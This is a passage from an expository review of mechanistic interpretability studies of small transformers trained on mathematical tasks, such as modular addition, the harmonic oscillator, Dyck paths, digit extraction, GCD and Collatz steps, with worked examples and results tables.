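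None of this is strong evidence. The researchers changed some of the input points to see how attention shifted, but did not replace internal activations to see whether the equation changed. The failed probes don't rule out much either, since a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in another form. The researchers themselves concluded that their results were preliminary.

### Testing for a known numerical method

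In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) listed methods that a network might use, worked out which intermediate quantity each method has to compute, and then looked for those quantities inside the network.

Their test case was the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Its position x obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω₀²x = 0,

where ω₀ sets the frequency and γ the damping. The network read a series of positions and velocities at equal time steps Δt and predicted the next pair. It therefore neither read nor wrote formulas, but it had to work out the consequences of a differential equation that it was never shown.

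If s is the pair (x, v) of position and velocity, the equation becomes s′ = As, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ). Kantamneni and colleagues considered three ways to get from one state to the next:

| Method | Next state | Intermediate quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Weighted sum of earlier states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | sₙ + AΔt sₙ + (AΔt)²sₙ/2 + … | Powers of AΔt |
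| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) sₙ | e^(AΔt) |

The first two are approximations that work well only for small time steps. For example, an undamped spring with ω₀ = 1 that starts at rest at x = 1 passes through x = 0 with velocity −1 after a quarter of a period, when Δt = π/2. The matrix exponential gives exactly this result, while a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives a position of −0.23 and a velocity of −0.92. Some of the training data had time steps as long as a full period, where the error would be far larger.

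The researchers trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and one attention head per layer. They tested four things: whether a linear probe could recover the intermediate quantity, whether more accurate networks encoded it better, how much of the variation in a layer's activations the quantity explained, and whether the network still worked when those activations were replaced with ones calculated from the quantity alone. The table gives the results for undamped springs, with those for damped, oscillating springs in brackets.

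| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (1 is perfect) | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
| Correlation with accuracy | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| Networks that beat guessing after replacement | 11 of 25 (–) | 11 of 25 (–) | 18 of 25 (–) |

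For undamped springs, the matrix exponential scored highest on every test. The first two tests show only correlation, and all three quantities did fairly well on them. This is partly because the quantities depend on each other, since e^(AΔt) is the sum of all the terms in the Taylor expansion. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone, and the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real ones. Those methods may therefore do well on the probes only because their quantities are related to e^(AΔt).

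In the replacement test, which is the strongest, errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential than with the other methods. When the researchers calculated the new activations for a different time step, the network made predictions as if the data had that time step. However, doing better than guesswork is a weak standard, and seven of the 25 networks did not meet it.

The list of methods also leaves out at least one exact alternative. For an undamped spring,

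xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ω₀Δt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁,

and the same rule holds for the velocity. A network that used this rule would have to compute cos(ω₀Δt), which is also an entry of e^(AΔt), so it could do well on all four tests without using the matrix exponential. The results are better evidence that the networks compute how far the oscillation advances in one time step than that they use a particular formula to apply it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may combine the matrix exponential with other methods.

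A network's architecture partly determines what it can compute. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) show that a single attention head could not apply a rule like the one above, because its weights are never negative. It can average earlier states but not subtract one from another, so its predictions are too smooth. This limit need not apply to networks with more layers.

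The evidence is much weaker for damped springs, where all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The networks may have used a method that was not on the list. They may also have needed less precision, because a damped spring comes to rest. Networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict heavily damped ones, which return to rest without oscillating. The textbook solution contains sines and cosines for the first kind but not for the second, so Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks use a numerical method that works for both.

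A network can predict accurately without such a compact method. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted planets' orbits well. When the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each part of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the same kind of problem with continuous outputs and noise in the input. These transformers learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. They came closer to Newton's laws only with a further change that favoured recent time steps. So a finding about one network's method may not hold for another that predicts equally well but was trained differently.

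### What could carry over to an integrator

The circuits are all in the encoder, where NeSymReS and Lample and Charton's integrator differ most. NeSymReS's encoder reads data points and has to infer a sine from numbers, while the integrator's encoder receives sin or cos as a token and has to work out what integration does to it. The 57 components of the sine circuit have no counterparts in the integrator, even though both encoders have six layers of the same width. The two models are most alike in their decoders, which write the same kind of formula in the same notation.

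The finding most likely to carry over to integrators is that the decoder defaults to common operators when it gets no information from the encoder. An integrator's decoder probably behaves similarly, since it also learns which tokens tend to follow each other in its training answers. Researchers could measure this by replacing the encoder's output with its average over many integrands and recording what the decoder writes. They would need that baseline before they could interpret any circuit for + or ×.

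The choice of patching method would matter at least as much. Resample patching needs altered problems, and a small change to an integrand can leave it without an elementary integral. For example, the integral of 2x cos(x²) is sin(x²), but removing the x leaves 2cos(x²), which has no elementary integral and is unlike anything in the training data. Mean patching avoids this because it doesn't need an altered version of each integrand.

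A circuit for one operator would explain only a small part of an integral. The integral of x² sin(x) is −x² cos(x) + 2x sin(x) + 2cos(x). A circuit that made the decoder write cos in the right two places would not explain the powers and coefficients, and a single wrong coefficient makes the whole answer wrong. The monomial circuit covers a class of formulas, which is a step towards explaining larger pieces, but it does not explain how a problem relates to its solution.

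For that relation, Kantamneni and colleagues' approach is more promising than their result. Integration by parts reduces the integral of x² sin(x) to the simpler integral of x cos(x), which is x sin(x) + cos(x). Another method assumes that the answer has the form P(x) cos(x) + Q(x) sin(x), where P and Q are polynomials, and solves for their coefficients without computing the simpler integral. A computer algebra system could supply that integral for thousands of similar problems, so researchers could probe the network for it and then try to replace it. They would have to look at several points in the answer, because an end-to-end solver may start writing before it finishes the calculation. After the decoder writes −x² cos(x), the rest of the answer is twice the simpler integral, and the network may compute that integral only then.

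## Algorithms recovered from small networks

Finding a circuit shows which components a network needs, but not what they compute. For a few very small networks, researchers have also worked out the computation in enough detail to write it as an algorithm. None of these networks integrates; they add remainders, rearrange paths or extract digits, and explaining how they do even these tasks took a great deal of work.

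### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo p gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. The model had four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and it read a and b as one token each. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible problems, and the researchers used 30% of them for training and the rest for testing.

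They found that the network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds angles. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the frequency k is a whole number. It does the same for b, and then combines the two using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, the first line gives 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623. This is the cosine of a seventh of a turn, which is the position of 1 on the circle. Each candidate answer c then receives the score

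cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong. The network computes it at several frequencies and adds the results. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
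| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the margin would be tiny. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. Adding waves of several frequencies widens the margin, because they all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues' network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

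### Testing the explanation

The researchers found these frequencies by using a Fourier transform to split the network's weights and activations into waves. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output.

Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations to test whether the network depends on these waves, which a good fit alone doesn't show. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output significantly raised the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from a trigonometric formula raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy. By contrast, removing the ten directions through which the MLP passes the five sines and five cosines to the output made the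 network worse than a uniform guess.

Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with a formula for what those neurons compute, which gives much stronger evidence than van Breda and Acar had for their sine circuit.

The network learned its training problems quickly but failed on the test problems until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly began to solve them. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance during training with only the five key frequencies, and again without them. They found that the algorithm had formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, which accuracy alone could not show. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers.

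### A second algorithm for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59. In some, they fixed the attention weights so that the network always drew equally on a and b. These networks seemed to use a different method from the Clock method described above, and the researchers named it Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. That requires absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, but no multiplication. The score becomes

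|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The additional factor depends on the difference between a and b. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, it shrinks the three waves to 62%, 22% and 90% of their full height. If a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle for a given frequency, their midpoint is near the centre, so that frequency contributes almost nothing.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this prediction by keeping only one circle at a time in the network's representation of numbers. In the network with fixed attention, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between a and b. Keeping three circles raised overall accuracy to 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention solved every problem with three circles. Both networks solve every problem when left intact.

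Many other networks may use neither method. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left a detailed analysis of the others to future work.

Later studies question whether Clock and Pizza are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined Zhong and colleagues' published networks and hundreds of their own. They found the same disc of midpoints in both types, and concluded that both use the same algorithm and that the Clock, as described, does not occur in practice. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the output of a supposed Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect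 fit). Many neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which compensated when a and b were nearly opposite.

The dispute is about how these networks get from a and b to a + b. It doesn't affect the finding that they represent numbers as waves and score each c by cosines of a + b − c. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) found this wave-based method with every training rule that led to grokking, but the effective number of neurons using it ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256, depending on the rule. The size of a circuit may therefore reflect how a network was trained more than how hard its task is. The same could be true of van Breda and Acar's 57 components for sine.

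### What the last step cost

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b, but not how. Running the network on every input confirms that it happens without explaining it. Yip and colleagues worked out the method for networks with fixed attention. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to a wave with its own phase φ. It then contributes to the score for c in proportion to a second wave, whose phase is 2φ. Added over many neurons, these contributions approximate the integral

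∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over φ from −π to π. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method for estimating an area. This is numerical integration, which the network uses only as a means of adding, and it has no connection with finding antiderivatives.

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the approximation was off by 3 to 5%. The best they could prove without running every input was an error below 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron wrote the same main frequency it read, and most of the detailed checks used only those 100.

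Explaining how a one-layer network adds two numbers took several teams several years. The guarantee is still loose, and about a third of the networks don't fully fit the description. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took significant manual effort.

### Looking in the right coordinates

Networks also learn to multiply modulo p, but for a while their method seemed to have no clear structure. Their weights appeared to contain waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains this as a result of using a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are

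3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1,

so every non-zero number is a power of 3. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add the exponents 1 and 5 to get 6, and 3⁶ = 1 is the answer. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain and the network turns out to be adding exponents.

Researchers may find no structure in a network because they are looking for the wrong kind. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer encoder-decoder to compute aᵇ modulo c, reaching about 80% accuracy. They plotted the trained network's number representations and coloured them by parity, smallest prime factor, number of divisors and other properties, but found no clear pattern. Yet during training, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 had jumped from 20% to 100% within the same 25 epochs. All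 four are multiples of 23, so the network had probably learned something they share that the plots did not show.

### From one attention head to a theorem

In these examples, researchers already knew the mathematics and looked for it in the network. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) used a network to find an algorithm that was new to them.

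A Dyck path is a sequence of one-level steps up or down that starts and ends at level 0 and never goes below it. If 1 means up and 0 means down, the path 110100 climbs to level 2, drops to 1, returns to 2 and descends to 0. The zeta map converts each Dyck path into another of the same length. Mathematicians use it to prove the equivalence of two definitions of the q,t-Catalan numbers, which refine the count of Dyck paths. Software can already compute the map, so the researchers were looking for a new way to describe it.

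The researchers began with transformers that had four encoder layers and four decoder layers, with eight attention heads per layer. These were more than 99% accurate on paths of 22 to 32 steps. The researchers then reduced the design to one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head. This smaller network was still almost perfect on the 742,900 paths of 26 steps. Because it had only one head, they could trace which input steps the decoder used as it generated its output.

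For the first output step, the decoder attended to steps at the highest levels. It then often moved right along consecutive downward steps, each one level lower than the last. It largely ignored upward steps, and accuracy barely changed when Huang and colleagues blocked its attention to them. A linear probe of the encoder recovered the levels with 84% accuracy. The regular attention patterns and the probe result suggested that the model used a procedure organized by level.

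Huang and colleagues turned these clues into an explicit algorithm, the scaffolding map. It starts at the level of the highest peaks, which are upward steps immediately followed by a downward one, and works down one level at a time. Each peak sends out markers, one moving right along downward steps and one moving left along upward steps. At each level, the algorithm reads the new peaks and the marked steps from right to left and copies them to the output. For 110100, with steps numbered 1 to 6, it proceeds as follows:

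- **Level 2.** The peaks are steps 4 and 2, both upward, so the algorithm writes 11. It places markers on steps 5, 3 and 1.
- **Level 1.** Steps 5, 3 and 1 are down, down and up, so it writes 001. The marker on step 5 moves to step 6, and the other two have nowhere to go.
- **Level 0.** Step 6 is down, so it writes 0.

The result is 110010. The standard algorithm instead lists the level at which each upward step begins, here 0, 1, 1, and builds the output by scanning that list repeatedly. Huang and colleagues proved that the two algorithms agree on Dyck paths of every length, apart from a convention about reading direction. The proof does not rely on the network, which was trained on only one length.

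The theorem holds, but it is less certain that the network follows this algorithm. Huang and colleagues call the network's method a "fuzzy" version of it and cite the imperfect probe as one sign. Half the procedure also has no direct counterpart in the attention patterns, because the left-moving markers read upward steps, which the decoder mostly ignores. The researchers add that larger networks may use more complicated methods, and that even small networks may learn different solutions when trained from different random weights.

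The evidence is weakest for the levels themselves, because Huang and colleagues read them with a probe but did not remove them to see if the output changed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) ran that kind of test on a related task in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their two-layer networks predicted closing brackets in sequences such as ([{}]), where the depth, or number of open brackets, corresponds to the level. Probes could partly recover the depth, but removing the directions they used had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random link. Depth may still have a role, since further tests suggested that the same directions help determine where the network attends.

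### Readable but not used

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) chose a task with an obvious method so they could test whether a network used it. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the network has to find the digit at position D of N written in base B, counting from 0 on the right. This digit is the remainder when ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ (N/Bᴰ rounded down) is divided by B.

For example, D = 1 for the second digit from the right of 100 in base 7. Dividing 100 by 7 and rounding down gives 14, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 7, so the digit is 0. This is correct because 100 = 2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2, which is 202 in base 7.

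Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On pairs of N and B held out of training, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy. Linear probes found every quantity in the calculation, in roughly the expected order:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Best probe score (1 is perfect) | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 7 | 1.00 | Position of D, start of the network |
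| N/Bᴰ | 14.29 | 0.96 | Position of D, early layer |
| ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ | 14 | 0.96 | Position of D, early layer |
| The digit | 0 | 0.94 | Output position, last layer |

These results fit the textbook method but don't establish that the network uses it. The probes also recovered much of the same information from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as much as after training. Random layers still mix information about N, B and D, so a probe can extract a quantity that the network never learned to calculate.

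Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions take from the position of D. They replaced that information with what the output positions would have taken from there in a different problem. Suppose the second problem has N = 110 instead of 100. Its quotient is 15 and its digit is 1, so if the output relied on the quotient stored at D, the answer should change from 0 to 1. In the experiment, changing only N or only B never altered the answer. But when the second problem had a different D, the network gave that problem's answer 99.84% of the time. In the example, replacing D = 1 with D = 0 would change the answer from 0 to 2, the last digit of 202.

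The output thus reads from this position which digit to extract, but not the quotient. It does so mainly in the early layers, since blocking this link in the last six of the ten layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in the first two lowered accuracy to 73%. A search for a sparse circuit found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that joined only at the output. With a fifth of the possible attention links, the networks were still right 93.4% of the time, and the three circuits were almost identical.

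Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs. The network may calculate a quotient there, so their result rules out one way of carrying out the textbook method, but not the method itself. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that the directions found by linear probes had no special causal role in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes.

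Both of Darade and Thorat's controls would be useful for studying networks trained to integrate. Probing an untrained copy of Lample and Charton's network would show how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself and the input format. Replacing only what the decoder reads from a given position would show whether the decoder uses the information there.

### What made these networks tractable

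The table compares these networks with Lample and Charton's integrator.

| Task | Possible inputs | Length of answer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 1 token | 1 layer, 4 heads |
| Zeta map, 26 steps | 742,900 | 26 steps | 1 encoder and 1 decoder layer, 1 head each |
| Digit extraction | 29,000 pairs of N and B, several digits each | 2 digits | 10 layers, 12 heads each |
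| Integration | About 10³⁴ formulas with 15 operators | Usually dozens of tokens | 6 encoder and 6 decoder layers, 8 heads each |

Researchers could test their explanations of the smaller networks on every input or a large share of them. For integration, they can test only a sample of inputs, which has the biases of the method that generated it. A network can be hard to explain even when its task has few inputs and very short answers, as with digit extraction, whose last step remains unexplained in a 10-layer network.

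Each task also had an exact theory, so researchers knew what to look for, such as waves, exponents or levels. Integration partly shares this advantage, because Liouville's theorem describes the form of the answer and software can compute the intermediate results of known methods. But these methods manipulate formulas, and nobody knows which coordinates would make a network's version of them visible, as ordering by exponent did for multiplication.

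Integration also combines several operations, whereas modular addition is only one. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studied a simple task that combines two, looking up a variable and adding. Its two-layer network solved problems such as b + 19 modulo 59 after reading that b = 17. Attention looked up the value of b, and one MLP did the addition whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables. The part of the network responsible for addition was 99.94% accurate when run alone. A network that integrates may also reuse one component for every sum or product, which would make it easier to explain than its size suggests, but this is still a hypothesis.

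A more promising start would be to train a new network on a small family of integrals. Polynomials of degree at most 3, with whole-number coefficients from −5 to 5, multiplied by sin(x), make 11⁴ = 14,641 integrands, about as many as there are problems in addition modulo 113. Researchers could check every input and look for two known methods, integration by parts and solving for the coefficients of the answer. They could then reduce the network to a single attention head, as Huang and colleagues did, if it stayed accurate. Any explanation they found might not apply to Lample and Charton's network, but it would be the first for any network that integrates.

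## Rules recovered from inputs and outputs alone

Researchers can also learn a lot about a network without looking at its weights or activations. They choose a task whose mathematics they understand well, run the trained network on many inputs, and search for a rule that predicts its answers. Wrong answers are the most useful, because methods that give the same right answers can fail in different ways.

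### A list of divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million. The networks read the numbers as digits in a chosen base. In base 10, the pair 8 and 12 becomes + 8 + 1 2, and the answer, 4, is written + 4.

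The base-10 network was right on 84.7% of random pairs, which is less impressive than it seems because most random pairs have a small GCD. The probability that the GCD equals k is about 6/(π²k²), so 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1 and another 15% have a GCD of 2. When Charton tested the network on about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100, it got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right.

The other 87 values were wrong in a completely regular way. For almost every pair with the same GCD, the network gave the same answer, and one rule predicts what it was. The network has in effect learned a list of numbers, and it outputs the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list up to 100 is

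1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80, 100.

The GCD of 60 and 90 is 30, and their common divisors are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30. The network's list of possible answers contains no multiples of 3, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. The rule predicts the largest of these, 10. In Charton's test, the network answered 10 for every pair with a GCD of 30.

This mistake is good evidence that the network doesn't use the standard method, Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and replaces the larger with the remainder, until the remainder is 0. Dividing 90 by 60 leaves 30, and dividing 60 by 30 leaves 0, so the greatest common divisor is 30. The algorithm treats the factor 3 like any other, so a network that followed it should not lose that factor every time.

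The rule also predicts the overall accuracy. Adding up 6/(π²k²) for each number k on the list gives 84.3%, close to the 84.7% that Charton measured. His appendix gives a prediction of 88.6%, but its formula combines the factors 2 and 5 incorrectly.

### Why the base matters

Every number on the list is a product of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2, 5 or 10 divides a number, and the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 30, whose digits run from 0 to 29, the last digit also shows whether 3 divides a number. The base-30 network correctly answered 30 for the GCD of 60 and 90, which are written 2 0 and 3 0 in that base. Because 31 is prime, the last digit in base 31 shows only whether 31 divides a number, and the base-31 network answered 1 for every GCD up to 100 that wasn't a multiple of 31.

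Base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, did best in these first experiments, with 38 correct values. Network size made almost no difference. In base 30, networks with about 300,000 weights and about 700 million weights were both right on 93% of random pairs.

Charton's account of how the networks test divisibility is less exact than his rule for their answers. He writes that they learn only the divisors they can test from the last two digits. This fits the base-210 network, which learned to test divisibility by 4 but not by 8. But the base-10 network also learned to test divisibility by 8 and 16, which requires the last three and four digits, respectively.

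The list grows several values at a time during training, because when the network learns a new prime power, it also learns that power's products with numbers already on the list. In base 30, the network started with 17 correct values. After about 50 rounds of 300,000 examples each, it learned 25, and with it 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8, 24, 40 and 72 at about round 220, and 27 and 54 at about round 660.

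With large bases, networks eventually learned primes that do not divide the base. In base 1000, one network made no visible progress for about 100 rounds. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds, and it went on to learn GCDs that are multiples of 3. Charton compares this to grokking, though these networks saw new examples throughout, so they had nothing to memorize first.

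### From 38 to 91 correct values

Charton extended the list by changing the training pairs. At first he drew the numbers uniformly up to a million, so 90% of them were above 100,000 and pairs such as 6 and 9 almost never appeared. He then drew them so that one-digit numbers were as common as six-digit ones. In a third set of experiments, he also made large GCDs more common, with the probability of a GCD k proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². He kept the inputs in the test pairs uniform. The table gives the number of correct values out of 100.

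| Training pairs | Base 10 | Best base |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 | 38 |
| More small numbers | 48 | 73 |
| More small numbers and more large GCDs | 65 | 91 |

The rule still held, and it explains the remaining errors. The best networks had learned every number up to 100 except the nine primes from 59 to 97.

Making all GCDs equally common in training broke the rule. A base-10 network trained this way was right on 81% of random pairs after round 266, 6% after round 267 and 4% after round 268. It still put pairs into the same groups, such as the one containing GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9, but it no longer always answered with the smallest member. For that group, it gave 1 in round 266 and 73 in round 268. The smallest member is the best answer for a network that can't distinguish the members if it is also the most common, as it is in the original training pairs. When all GCDs are equally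 common, every member of the group is an equally good answer, so training no longer favors the smallest.

In base 1000, the answers were even less predictable. At one point the network gave 18 different answers for GCDs in the group of 1, but it later learned 95 of the 100 values, more than any network that followed the rule. Networks with some larger bases learned 99. A simple rule may therefore describe a stage of learning or an effect of the training data, rather than the best way for a network to do the task.

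Some rules also have to include guessing. The Möbius function of a number is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides the number. Otherwise, it is 1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 gives 0, 6 gives 1 and 30 gives −1. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) reports that small transformers learned to detect square factors to some extent, but guessed between 1 and −1. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) supports this with proofs that several types of learning method need impractically many examples to learn the sign from a number's digits. The proofs cover a simplified form of the usual training procedure.

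### Two loops of unknown length

The GCD task has only a few likely answers. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, applied the same approach to a function with millions of values, the long Collatz step. It is based on the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 and an even one with n/2. A long step starts from an odd number, applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd. From 11, the sequence goes 11, 17, 26, 13, so the answer is 13.

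Let k be the number of times the first operation applies and k′ the number of halvings. For 11, k = 2 and k′ = 1. The answer is

κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′,

which gives (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13. The arithmetic is easy once k and k′ are known, but both depend on n.

The researchers trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy varied widely with the base:

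| Accuracy (%) | Bases |
|---|---|
| Over 99 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 18, 24, 32, 36, 40, 48, 56 |
| 91–99 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 20, 22, 28, 30, 34, 42, 44, 50, 52, 54 |
| 88–89 | 26, 33, 46 |
| 81–82 | 9, 15, 17, 38, 45 |
| 70–71 | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 |
| 59–66 | 43, 57 |
| 55–56 | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 |
| 37 | 11 |
| 25 | 3 |

Many bases shared nearly the same accuracy. The networks also passed through the same levels during training, jumping from 25% to 37%, 55%, 71% and so on. Charton and Narayanan found that each jump came from a class of inputs with the same last digits in binary, whatever base the network used. A network was nearly always right on the classes it had learned and nearly always wrong on the others. These are the first classes:

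| Binary ending | k | k′ | Share of odd numbers (%) | Accuracy with all classes so far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1011 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1101 | 1 | 2 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 00111 | 3 | 1 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | 1, 2 and 4 | 3, 2 and 1 | 15.6 | 71.9 |

The number 11 is 1011 in binary, so it belongs to the second class.

Each class corresponds to one pair of loop lengths. The value of k is the number of 1s at the end of the binary form. The value of k′ also depends on the ending, but less obviously. Suppose k = 1, so n = 4m + 1. The first operation gives 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1. If m is even, 3m + 1 is odd and the step is complete, so k′ = 1. In this case n is one more than a multiple of 8, so its binary form ends in 001. Charton and Narayanan prove that the binary ending determines k′ in every case. They found the theorem by looking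 at which inputs their networks got right, though Charton notes in the slides of a talk, *Mathematical Discovery*, that it is related to a 2006 result.

### Errors with the wrong loop length

The same description predicts most of the mistakes. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2 times the right answer. The network had in effect stopped halving too soon. When k = 1, the base-27 network could handle up to three halvings. The number 53 needs four, since the sequence goes 53, 80, 40, 20, 10, 5, so the description predicts that the network would answer 10, twice the right answer.

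If k is larger than any value the network has learned, the network usually answers as if k were the largest it has learned and k′ were 1. For example, 31 has k = 5 and leads to 121. A network that had learned k only up to 4 would give about 80, or two-thirds of the right answer.

In even bases, errors of the first type are usually off by a small additional amount. Every answer in the training data is odd, and in an even base the last digit shows whether a number is odd. The networks learned to end their answers with an odd digit, so they could not write exactly twice the right answer. In base 26, more than a fifth of the wrong answers were also missing their final digit.

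Charton and Narayanan state that their analysis accounts for 97% of errors on average, although their abstract gives the figure as over 90%. The best networks made only about 250 errors in 100,000 tests, mostly on inputs with very large k. The wrong answers were usually within 1% of the correct one and matched about half of its digits.

The networks learn common classes before rare ones, but rarity may not be the reason. Making large values of k more common in the training data cut every odd-base network's accuracy to almost zero, and most even-base networks did no better or got worse. The same kind of change had the opposite effect with the GCD. Accuracy may have fallen because drawing k evenly from 1 to 16 cuts the easiest class from 25% of the training data to about 3%, leaving too few easy examples for the network to learn from first.

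Two further experiments make the networks' success in odd bases harder to explain. Charton and Narayanan trained new networks to output only k and k′, which looks easier than the full task. Odd-base networks got stuck at 25%, always outputting 1 and 1, and the base-46 network reached 56%, compared with 89% on the full task. The researchers also trained networks to convert numbers between bases, which worked only when one base was a multiple of the other. Networks given odd-base inputs thus behave as if they had access to the last binary digits, but they are unlikely to get them by converting the whole number, and the researchers call this a mystery.

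### Predictions before training

The researchers derived all these rules from answers they had already seen. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) instead predicted, before training, how many different training numbers a network would need in each base. The task was a single step, n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n.

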